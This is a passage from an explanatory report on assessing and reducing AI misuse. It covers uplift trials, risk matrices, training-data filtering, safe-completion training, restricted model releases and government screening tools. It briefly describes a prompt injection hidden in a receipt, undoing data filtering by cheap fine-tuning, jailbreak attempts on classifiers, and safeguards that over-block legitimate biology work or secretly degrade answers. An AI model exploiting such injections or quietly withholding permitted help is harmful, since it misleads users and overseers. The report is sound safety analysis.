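Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial on that question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them access to a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. About half had only the internet. The others also had the best models then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. The judges did not know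 which participants had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if the models had doubled the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they got stuck. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence against a modest one.

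Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank RAND, traced part of the model group's low success rate on one task to faulty plans, which people could prepare entirely on a computer. That explanation is less reassuring than the one given by some commentators, who took the result as proof that biology depends on practical skill that no chatbot can teach. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having got the materials right, of whom 12 went on to succeed at the bench. From the participants' notebooks, the reanalysis found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Their success rate at the practical step may therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than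 the 21% implied by the original count.

Many of the others had received wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So the 2025 trial probably understates how much a current model could help a beginner, though by an unknown amount.

Models already helped novices substantially on tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the tests, and novices with models beat experts without them on three. Nearly 90%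 of the participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, as in the medical study. That gap harms patients, but it also gives some protection against would-be attackers. The protection is unreliable because the gap shrinks as people get better at using models or hand more of the work over to them. An uplift figure measured with beginners today will therefore probably go out of date, even if the model never changes.

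Researchers also have to decide what "without the system" means. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared novices using its model Beam with a group using Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, rather than with novices using the internet. Both groups wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The trial was too small to produce a statistically significant result, and Reflection treated it as one input among several.

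Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for measuring what Beam's release adds when Kimi K3 is already available. But if every developer uses an existing model as its baseline, each can truthfully report a small uplift while the total keeps growing. If five successive models are each 20% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the fifth is about two and a half times as helpful as whatever came before the first. A developer can guard against this by also reporting a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without any AI.

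### Rating matrices

Few teams can run a 153-person trial for every misuse on their list. Many instead use a rating matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. A team might rate a misuse "possible" and "major", find the square where the two meet, and read off a colour or a score. This takes minutes, and people from different departments can understand the result.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that such scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different sorts of risk or allocate money. It cites earlier work by the risk analyst Cox, among others.

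Multiplying likelihood and severity ratings can give different scores to risks with the same expected harm. Suppose a team rates both from 1 to 5, where each step up means ten times as much. A very rare catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a middling risk scores 3 × 3 = 9. The catastrophe is a hundred times less likely but a hundred times more harmful, so the expected harm is the same. A team that works down the list by score will leave the catastrophe until much later. Adding the ratings would fix this case, but many matrices don't define their steps in numbers, so arithmetic on their ratings doesn't mean very much.

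The bands can also be very wide. In Khlaaf's example of biased output, the likelihood band covered a hundredfold range, so two risks in the same square of such a grid can differ that much in likelihood. Ratings also depend on how a team divides up its list of risks. "Telephone fraud" might rate as likely, but if the team splits it into ten kinds, each may rate as unlikely, and the whole problem looks smaller. An ordinary matrix has no place to record what would have happened without the system.

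Risk matrices are good enough to separate clearly trivial risks from clearly serious ones. They may also be the best available tool for harms such as discrimination, which are hard to quantify. They are less reliable for choosing between two risks in the middle of the grid.

### Splitting a misuse into steps

For the risks that matter most, an assessor can replace the single rating with a model of how the harm would happen. Ziosi and colleagues sketch a simple model of a ransomware attack, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In their model, a moderately skilled group collects the email addresses of small businesses, writes convincing messages, produces the malicious software and carries out the attack. AI can reduce the time or expertise needed at each step, so the group can attack more businesses and succeed more often.

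The assessor estimates each step separately, first without AI and then with it. The changes multiply, so if AI made attacks 50% more numerous, 50% more likely to succeed and 50% more harmful to each victim, expected harm would be almost 3.4 times as high. Someone guessing the overall effect directly might well have put the increase at about 50%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach in detail. The researchers choose a set of attack scenarios and estimate the risk from each without AI. Human experts and language models then estimate how each factor would change for a model with a given score on tests of hacking skill. The researchers join the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities where the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. A computer draws a value for every factor from its plausible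 range, calculates the total harm, and repeats the process many times. This produces a spread of possible totals, and the researchers can see which factor contributes most to the uncertainty. They can also distinguish an increase in the number of attacks from an increase in their effectiveness, which call for different safeguards.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader method. Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to work out which sequences of events could damage a reactor's core and how likely each one is. They can do this partly because a reactor has parts, such as pumps and valves, with known failure rates. A neural network has no such parts, and it may behave in ways its designers never considered.

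Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors start from the general aspects of an AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and what it can act on. The assessors trace paths from those aspects to harm in the world, and also work backwards from possible harms to the aspects that could cause them. For each path, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is seldom enough data for a precise probability. They record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

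The bands resemble those of a rating matrix, but they represent actual quantities, so an assessor can combine them and compare them with later evidence. The result can still be very uncertain. If the estimates for five steps in a chain are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, multiplying them gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of 243. Independent errors partly cancel, but experts who share the same assumptions tend to err in the same direction.

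Converting test scores into probabilities of harm is probably the weakest step in these models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests measure what a model can do, not the risk it poses, and that there is little guidance on estimating risk from capability. Similarly, researchers in the medical study could predict almost nothing about how patients would fare from exam scores.

When there is no data, modellers ask experts for estimates, and the laboratory trial offered a rare chance to check those estimates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, before the trial's results were known. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters predicted 12% of the internet group and 27%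 of the model group would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated how well beginners would do in both groups.

That is only one trial, and the forecasters may have been wrong mainly about one summer's AI models. Still, an assessor who had put their estimate into a risk model would have set the success rate with AI about five times too high. Because the risk model is broken into steps, the assessor could replace that one number and run it again. A team that had only written "high" in a risk matrix would not know which estimate to correct.

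## How can objectives and design be changed to reduce misuse?

An AI product has two kinds of objective. The first is the product's purpose, which the provider decides and describes in its sales material. The second is what the model learns to do. During training, a computer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers, so the developer's choice of what to score becomes the model's objective in practice.

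Developers can reduce misuse by changing a system's objective or its design. If pupils are getting a homework tutor to write their essays, the provider could change the product's purpose by selling it for mathematics only. Or it could change how the model responds when pupils still ask for an essay, by retraining it with a reward for useful hints and none for finished essays.

### Why a warning comes last

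The EU's machinery directive, a product-safety law, requires manufacturers first to remove hazards through design as far as possible, then to add protection against those they cannot remove, and finally to inform users about the remaining risk. Faberge, the maker of the cologne that burned a girl, could have followed the same order by looking first for a less flammable formula, then for a bottle that releases only a few drops at a time, and only then working on the wording of a label.

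A warning comes last because it leaves the hazard unchanged. It works only if the right person reads it, understands it and remembers it when it matters. Someone who intends harm will ignore it or get ideas from it. The person in danger may never see it. For example, a notice on a voice-cloning website doesn't reach a grandmother who gets a scam call in a cloned voice. Terms of service have the same weakness. A provider that forbids a use defines it as misuse, but the ban alone does little to reduce it.

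The order depends on customers not rebuilding the product, which is a reasonable assumption for a lathe. But some AI models are "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and train it further. People who do this can remove safeguards, including those built in from the start, so the developer also has to consider what it would take to undo each one.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers five current practices: filtering training data, further training, monitoring, access control and testing before release. These suit the report's focus on attackers who want weapons or want to break into computers. But a team can make some of the easiest changes while it is still deciding what to build, and those often prevent honest mistakes too.

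### Building less

One change is to narrow the system's purpose. Tan and colleagues note that risk rises with the variety of conditions a system has to handle and the number of people it affects. A cleaning robot meets fewer surprises in a flat than in a park, and a system that affects 42 people can probably do less damage than one used worldwide. A narrower purpose can reduce both accidental and intentional misuse, but only if the product enforces it. A chatbot meant for mathematics homework is not limited to that purpose if it also answers questions about medicines. Narrowing the purpose also means that the provider gives up part of its market and users lose good uses that nobody had planned.

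A team can also leave out a single feature. For example, a customer could trick the AI shop assistant that reads complaints and issues refunds by hiding an instruction in a receipt. If the assistant can only draft refunds for a clerk to approve, the same trick produces only a bad draft. The clerk may also catch the assistant's ordinary mistakes. However, reviewing drafts takes clerks' time, and clerks who have approved hundreds of good ones may stop reading them.

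The most drastic option is not to build the system. Microsoft turned down a California police department that wanted real-time facial recognition on officers' body and dashboard cameras during patrols, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. After an internal review, the company called this use "premature".

Officers who scanned faces on patrol would have been using the system as intended, so most of the other safeguards in this section would not have applied. Refusing to build a system prevents harm from both intended use and misuse, but it also gives up all the benefits and does not stop other suppliers from building one. Microsoft seems to have recognised this, because the same review helped persuade it that facial recognition needed laws.

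### Leaving knowledge out of the model

A developer building a general model can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material relevant to biological weapons removed. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the method a small AI model then reviewed some of them so that harmless ones could stay. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

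The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on the missing subject. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times as much as models given safety training after their initial training. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information they were given, for instance through a search tool.

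A model that is ten times as resistant may still not be very resistant. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' models for less than $100. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, which biologists use for tasks such as predicting the effects of a mutation.

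Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and compared models of different sizes. Larger models normally predict mutations better. With the filter, increasing model size produced only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins but 99% on other proteins, so the filter was fairly precise. But further training on the removed sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing time. Most of the loss was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family hardly changed across nine tests.

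Filtering training data is an inexpensive way to hinder attackers who lack the data or skill to retrain a model, but it only weakly hinders those who have both. It is more useful when the model stays on the developer's own computers, where customers cannot freely retrain it. It does little about accidental misuse and could make some of it worse, since a model trained without toxicology texts would give poor advice to a parent whose child has swallowed something.

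Some dangerous skills can also develop without specific training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it deliberately avoided training the model on hacking tasks. The model still became much better at them as its general ability rose. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 found software flaws 79.4% of the time, against 80% for Mythos 5, the company's strongest hacking model, but it turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, against 13 for Mythos 5 (Quartz, 2026). Leaving out the training may have limited Opus 5's ability to build working attacks, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether it did.

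### Training the model to answer safely

Developers long trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and comply with the rest, so a chatbot's response depended on how innocent the request sounded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that OpenAI's o3 model gave detailed figures for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise. When they reworded the question to sound more suspicious, o3 refused to give the same information.

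Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, changed the training so that it scored the answer rather than guessing at the user's motives:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose a fully detailed answer gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation that points the user to the fireworks regulations gets 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

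The researchers trained two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in this respect, and outside reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts. The new method reduced clearly unsafe answers by 33%. The share of answers that reviewers considered safe rose only from 87% to 90%, because most had been safe already. Helpfulness improved more, with reviewers preferring the new version 53% of the time and the old one 30%. On a separate set of 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were about equally safe and the new one was again more helpful. By an automated measure, the new version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illegal activity.

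This method can also reduce some accidental misuse, because a teenager who wants to make a firework without knowing how dangerous it is gets the same cautious answer as a bomb-maker. A licensed technician with a good reason to ask also gets that answer and will have to look up the figures elsewhere. A patient attacker might still put together a dangerous plan from many individually harmless answers.

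### Deciding who gets which version

When a skill is too useful to remove, a developer can restrict who can use it. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the Claude Mythos Preview model. Tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company decided not to release the model to the public because of these findings. It adds that the company's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this, so the decision rested on the managers' judgement.

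According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company instead gave the model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations in June and that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. That is good evidence that the partners benefited, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented.

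In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the industry time to prepare. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raises the objection that a restricted release concentrates power in one barely regulated company and gives thieves a stronger reason to steal the model. Adding partners only partly addresses this objection, since Anthropic still chooses them.

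The restriction on public access lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and was available only to vetted users. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers detect risky requests, mainly about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older, weaker model. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it updated the model in September, according to its later *System Card* (2026).

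The timing is a reason for some scepticism. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet produced safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its own "robust enough". It had some evidence, since outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the classifiers for rewards without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats them in general. But the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test.

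Passing a request to an older model removes the newest model's advantage, but an attacker can still get whatever help the older one gives. CyberScoop reports that the fallback model averaged about 5 out of 16 on a test of writing attacks, compared with nearly 10 for Mythos Preview.

Access restrictions depend on knowing who the customers are. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes that governments extend the "Know Your Customer" checks used in banking to several points in the AI supply chain. Companies that sell large amounts of computing power or access to risky capabilities would check who was buying, who ultimately controlled the access, and whether later activity looked suspicious. Such checks work against outsiders with bad intentions, but they require every customer to give up some privacy and complete paperwork, and they put independent researchers at a disadvantage against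 those with a university address. They also don't prevent honest mistakes, such as those a tired nurse might make at a verified hospital.

### Stopping honest mistakes

Accidental misuse usually calls for changes to what users see and what they can do. The order of remedies from product safety is useful here too. For the salesperson who chose "delete all orders" for one customer and deleted every customer's orders, the best remedy is to limit the command to the customer whose record is open, so that the misunderstanding does no harm. The next best is to keep deleted orders for a month so that somebody can restore them. These changes require a little programming and storage, and the first may annoy the rare administrator who wants to delete everything.

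A confirmation request is weaker. It might have worked if it had read "Delete 4,210 orders from 312 customers?", because that would have contradicted what the salesperson believed. Even then, people who see such messages several times a day learn to click through them, so designers should probably save them for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

Misunderstandings with a chatbot often begin with what the user leaves out, such as the symptoms that many people in the medical trial didn't mention at first. A provider could make the chatbot ask a fixed set of questions before giving advice. That would slow everyone down, and some frightened people would give up before the end.

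Developers have published much less about how well such measures work than about their defences against attackers. A provider could easily test them by randomly giving half its users the version with questions and counting how many in each half chose the right action. Any benefit would be limited to accidental misuse, since a fraudster would answer the questions falsely and click "yes".

### The voice service's new design

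The company that rebuilds patients' voices now limits its purpose to rebuilding the voices of patients who consent. It also changes the design so that each patient must read a script aloud, live, while the software checks that the words match. The script changes each time, so an old recording will not match. Microsoft took a similar approach with its synthetic-voice service. According to Biometric Update, Microsoft required customers to apply with an acceptable use, obtained speakers' consent, and built in technical measures to ensure that the speaker takes an active part.

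Suppose the change stops 90% of the fraud and the number of accounts stays about the same. Victims' yearly losses from fraud through the service fall from $180,000 to $18,000. The yearly cost of accidental misuse stays at $30,000, because the carer who makes an unrequested call is using a voice that the service was entitled to build. Accidental misuse is now the larger problem, and further work on fraud could save at most $18,000 a year.

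The company could have the tablet announce at the start of each phone call that someone is typing the words. This might prevent some of the carers' mistakes, but many patients would hate it, because they wanted the service in order to sound like themselves.

The new design also excludes patients who can no longer read a script aloud and have only old recordings, though they may need the service most. The company could accept these recordings once a clinic confirms the patient's identity and wishes, but fraudsters could pretend to qualify for any such exception.

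The $162,000 fall in victims' losses also overstates the redesign's benefit. The company had estimated that 60% of the fraud would have succeeded with other tools. If that is right, $97,200 of those losses would still occur through other tools, and the redesign would prevent $64,800. These numbers are all illustrative, but real developers also hear complaints that legitimate users lose out and that misuse moves to other tools.

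### What legitimate users lose

Safeguards can burden some users much more than others. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. A biologist would therefore run into the safeguards constantly, even though a novelist might never notice them.

Independent tests give some idea of how the safeguards affect technical work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from about 93% to 56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks the model handled itself and 17.6% for those sent to the weaker model, or 22.0% overall. Those figures imply that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, roughly three times the upper limit Anthropic gave for ordinary sessions.

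Anthropic replies that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses, which reduced biology diversions by about 85% in its tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is still unusable for professional biology research. Its separate programme for verified life scientists gives them access to models with looser safeguards.

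That reply is partly reasonable, because broad restrictions at launch do less damage if the developer keeps narrowing them, and a weaker answer is better than none. But although users can count the questions a safeguard blocks, nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented. This will make it hard for developers or critics to show whether the trade-off was worth it.

Legitimate users should at least know when a safeguard is affecting their work. Anthropic had planned to make its models less effective at helping people develop rival advanced language models, without telling users. After an outcry, it made the safeguard visible and admitted, in a statement quoted by Willison, "We made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard can cause accidental misuse, because a researcher who doesn't know about it may rely on a deliberately poor answer.

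### Does misuse just move elsewhere?

Attackers who run into a restriction may switch to another company's model or download one with no restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards.

How much misuse shifts to other tools probably depends on who is responsible. A criminal gang that makes its living from fraud will look for another tool. A man who wants to humiliate his former partner on impulse may not, particularly if the alternative takes technical skill to set up. Accidental misuse hardly shifts at all, because the people responsible don't intend it. The objection that safeguards only displace misuse is therefore much weaker for accidental misuse, which is a reason for developers to spend more on preventing it than they usually seem to.

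Even when misuse moves elsewhere, the delay can be valuable if people use it well. Microsoft wants governments and industry to strengthen likely targets after a new capability appears and before it spreads to everyone else. The Glasswing partners did this by looking for flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing the flaws rather than finding them. Any flaw left unrepaired will still be there when rival models arrive.

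GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides misuse into three stages, the first of which is an attacker gaining the necessary capability. Most of the safeguards in this section act at the first stage. They lose much of their value once an equally capable open-weight model is available, because an attacker can use that model instead of a restricted one. Its developer can't recall the copies, and if the developer filtered the training data, someone with the right data may be able to undo the effect of the filtering for about the cost of a restaurant meal.

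At that point, defences outside the model matter more. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends measures across society to complement technical safeguards against biological misuse. Microsoft, for instance, calls for better screening of customers and of the genetic sequences they order. For voice fraud, a bank could stop accepting a familiar voice as proof of identity, which would protect its customers regardless of the tool used to make the voice.

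## How do organisations screen systems to decide which need a formal assessment?

A redesign rarely removes every risk of misuse, and few organisations have the resources for a formal assessment of every system. Most therefore screen their systems first, often with a short form.

Screening can fail by letting a dangerous system through or by causing the organisation to spend weeks assessing a harmless one. Unnecessary assessments get noticed because the project team complains about the delay. If a dangerous system gets through, the harm may come a year later, and nobody may connect it with the screening form.

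### Lists, scores and reviewers

A city council that wants to use AI to sort tenants' repair requests by urgency could screen the system in any of three ways. An official could check whether the use is on a list of sensitive uses, perhaps under "housing". The official could instead fill in a questionnaire in which each answer earns points, and a total above a cut-off would lead to further assessment. Or the official could describe the system to a reviewer, who decides whether it needs a formal assessment.

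A list is quick to use and leaves little room for dispute, but it covers only the uses its writers thought of. A company that lists "medical advice" will assess its symptom checker but may overlook its general chatbot, which people also ask about chest pains. Lists also catch trivial systems in the fields they name, such as an assistant that helps hospital visitors find a parking space.

Scoring makes it easier to treat similar systems alike, and it can identify systems that raise many small concerns. However, a single serious concern may not earn enough points to reach the cut-off. For example, the council's system could leave a tenant with a gas leak waiting for days, but it may still score below the cut-off if everything else about it is ordinary. A team whose system scores just above the cut-off also has a reason to change its answers to lower the score.

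A reviewer might think of the gas leak even if it isn't on any form. But reviewers disagree and know some subjects better than others, and one from the project's own department may want the project to go ahead. Good reviewers are also scarce, so projects have to wait for review. Most organisations combine the three designs.

### Microsoft's Standard

In 2022, Microsoft updated its internal rules for AI products with version 2 of its *Responsible AI Standard*. Teams had to complete an impact assessment for every AI system early, typically while defining the product's purpose. Reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started. The team then had to review it at least once a year, whenever it added an intended use, and before each new release stage.

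Microsoft assessed every system, so its screening decided only which ones got extra oversight. Teams checked their system against the definitions of Restricted Uses and Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) explains that the company's Office of Responsible AI sets and updates specific limits on Restricted Uses, typically on their development or deployment. Sensitive Uses could significantly affect people or society, and teams have to notify the office about them.

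The same document defines "unsupported uses" as reasonably foreseeable uses that Microsoft did not design or evaluate the system for, or that it recommends customers avoid. This category is very close to reasonably foreseeable misuse, and teams would most naturally record accidental misuse there. But Microsoft describes only giving teams guidance on thinking through unsupported uses, whereas teams must refer a Sensitive Use to the office.

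Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the new version has separate requirements for models, for platforms on which customers build their own AI products, and for finished applications. In each case, the team must first "know" the technology by working out which capabilities or uses trigger further assessment. Core requirements apply to everything in a category, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations.

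For generative AI products, Microsoft employees now answer a few factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that apply. This is probably an improvement for non-experts, because most engineers can say whether a product remembers earlier conversations but may not know how risky that is. Microsoft has also added quality checks, which the new process needs because one wrong answer could lead to the wrong requirements being applied.

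A product needs a Sensitive Use review if its "foreseeable use or misuse" could have a consequential impact on a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A system that prioritises access to healthcare meets the first criterion. A factory safety system meets the second because a faulty alert could lead to injury, and cameras with image recognition in public spaces can meet the third by discouraging people from assembling.

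Microsoft's criteria include misuse, so a team can't avoid review by arguing that harm would occur only if a customer broke the rules. The criteria describe effects rather than fields, so they can also apply to products that nobody had imagined when Microsoft wrote them. But they still depend on somebody foreseeing the misuse. To partly address this, Microsoft started a programme in 2025 that looks for risks in new capabilities before formal policy covers them.

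Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out more than 450 Sensitive Use reviews and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI features and products. The Sensitive Uses team has handled over 1,900 submissions since 2019, so roughly a quarter came in that year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers.

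These numbers are large for an internal process, but they measure only how much work was done. Microsoft does not report how many products passed screening without a Sensitive Use review, or how many reviews ended in a redesign or a refusal. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the criteria are too strict or too loose.

The screening result also affects who tests a product. In 2025, Microsoft reported that its independent red team attacked the products it had designated high-risk, while product teams generally tested the others. If a dangerous product gets too low a rating, the people who built it do most of the testing.

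### Australia's threshold assessment

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) describes a two-step screening process for Australian government agencies. An official first checks whether the government's AI policy covers the planned use. The policy applies if the "use, misuse or failure" of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm. It also applies if the AI would materially influence administrative decisions, use personal or classified information, or reach the public without human review, or if the Digital Transformation Agency has designated the use as an elevated risk. Officials should look carefully at uses in fields such as health, recruitment and policing, but these are not automatically high-risk.

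If the policy applies, the official rates eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to people or the environment. A matrix combines each risk's likelihood and consequence into a rating of low, medium or high. If all eight are low and a second official agrees, the assessment can stop there. If any is medium or high, the agency must complete a full assessment, change the planned use until the rating falls to low, or abandon it.

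The highest rating becomes the overall rating, so low scores elsewhere cannot offset one serious risk. Officials who are uncertain or disagree must choose the higher rating. The matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's 2024 draft, *Threshold assessment*, also rated a "major" or "severe" harm as at least medium even when it was "rare".

It is sensible to let an agency change the use instead of completing the assessment, because agencies then have less paperwork if they choose a safer design. But officials may also be tempted to keep the design and describe it more favourably. The main check on this is the second official, who may know no more about AI than the first.

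Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to make the assessment compulsory for new uses, so the best evidence comes from a trial of the 2024 draft. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale* reports that 21 volunteer agencies assessed 43 uses. At least 22 of those assessments ended at the threshold stage, and only two uses received a high rating.

The agencies may have chosen simple projects, as many participants said. The Digital Transformation Agency also lists a more worrying possibility, that officials unfamiliar with AI rated risky uses as low risk. Nobody independently rated the same 43 uses, so how often this happened is unknown.

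Participants doubted some of the ratings. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, they said that officials "don't know what they don't know", and 43% of survey responses named the risk assessment as particularly challenging. The draft had told officials to rate each risk with its safeguards in place, so they had to judge both the risk and the quality of the safeguards at once. The agency concluded that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely. Officials now rate each risk before any new safeguards are applied.

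New South Wales has replaced what its AI office calls "subjective self-assessments" with a spreadsheet that sorts systems automatically. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reports that a public chatbot now automatically counts as high-risk and goes to a review committee if it collects sensitive personal information or influences advice. The office says the spreadsheet has cut assessment time from days to under 30 minutes, but this does not show that the sorting is more accurate.

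The Western Australian Government sends a project to an advisory board if its residual risk is mid-range or higher, if it costs more than $5 million, or if it has money from a particular fund. Cost is a poor measure of danger, since a cheap chatbot can mislead thousands of people, but an official will find it harder to understate a budget than a risk rating.

### Canada's scored levels

Canada's federal departments use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that is itself a compulsory risk assessment. The score determines how strict the later requirements are, including the type of peer review and how much humans must take part in decisions. The tool applies to systems that make or support an administrative decision about a client (Government of Canada, 2025). It would not cover an assistant that only helps staff write speeches, even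 if they seriously misused it.

The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total. A system that scores up to 25% of the points is at Level I, "little to no impact". Level II goes up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV, "very high impact", up to 100%.

The weights can dilute a severe harm in the overall score. The section on the system's impact, which covers people's rights, health and income, is worth at most 52 points, while the section on data is worth 55. A system with the maximum score for impact and no points for anything else would get 31% and land in Level II, "moderate impact". A system with no points for data could not reach Level IV, because the other sections add up to only 67%. These are extreme cases, since real systems will pick up some points in most sections.

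A further 41 questions cover safeguards. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for these, its risk score falls by 15%. The department's own answers could therefore move a system with 93 risk points from 55% to 47%, and so from Level III to Level II.

Canada and Australia also take opposite approaches to questions that officials can't answer. Canadian officials who don't know an answer must select the option with the lowest score, so a department that never looked for a problem can score lower than one that looked and found it. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before the system goes into use, which gives them a chance to fill the gaps, but they still have an incentive not to look for problems.

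Numerical scores can also make the process look more objective than it is. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) explains that Treasury Board officials set the points for each question by judging how important it is relative to the others, and that departments then assess themselves. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge, told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved over five years but remained uneven. He suggested that technical staff with no background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to complete them.

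However, Canada requires departments to publish their results. According to Kaye, immigration lawyers have used the published assessments to learn how automated systems sort their clients' applications. Outsiders who know the subject can also spot doubtful answers in a published assessment, which they cannot do with a company's internal review.

### The UK's toolkit

The British government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* for public bodies in September 2026. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, multiply the two scores, and compare the risk with their organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk its leaders will accept. The scoring guidance sets no common cut-off, so two departments could follow it correctly and reach opposite decisions about the same system.

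That flexibility may suit departments with very different work. But the guidance describes defining risk appetite as the hardest part, and a department that has not defined its appetite has nothing to compare its scores with. The lowest likelihood score also covers everything below 5%, so a catastrophe with a one-in-25 chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance get the same likelihood score.

### Which screenings cover misuse?

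All four include deliberate misuse in some form, but their coverage of accidental misuse is patchier.

| Screening | What leads to further scrutiny | Deliberate misuse | Accidental misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
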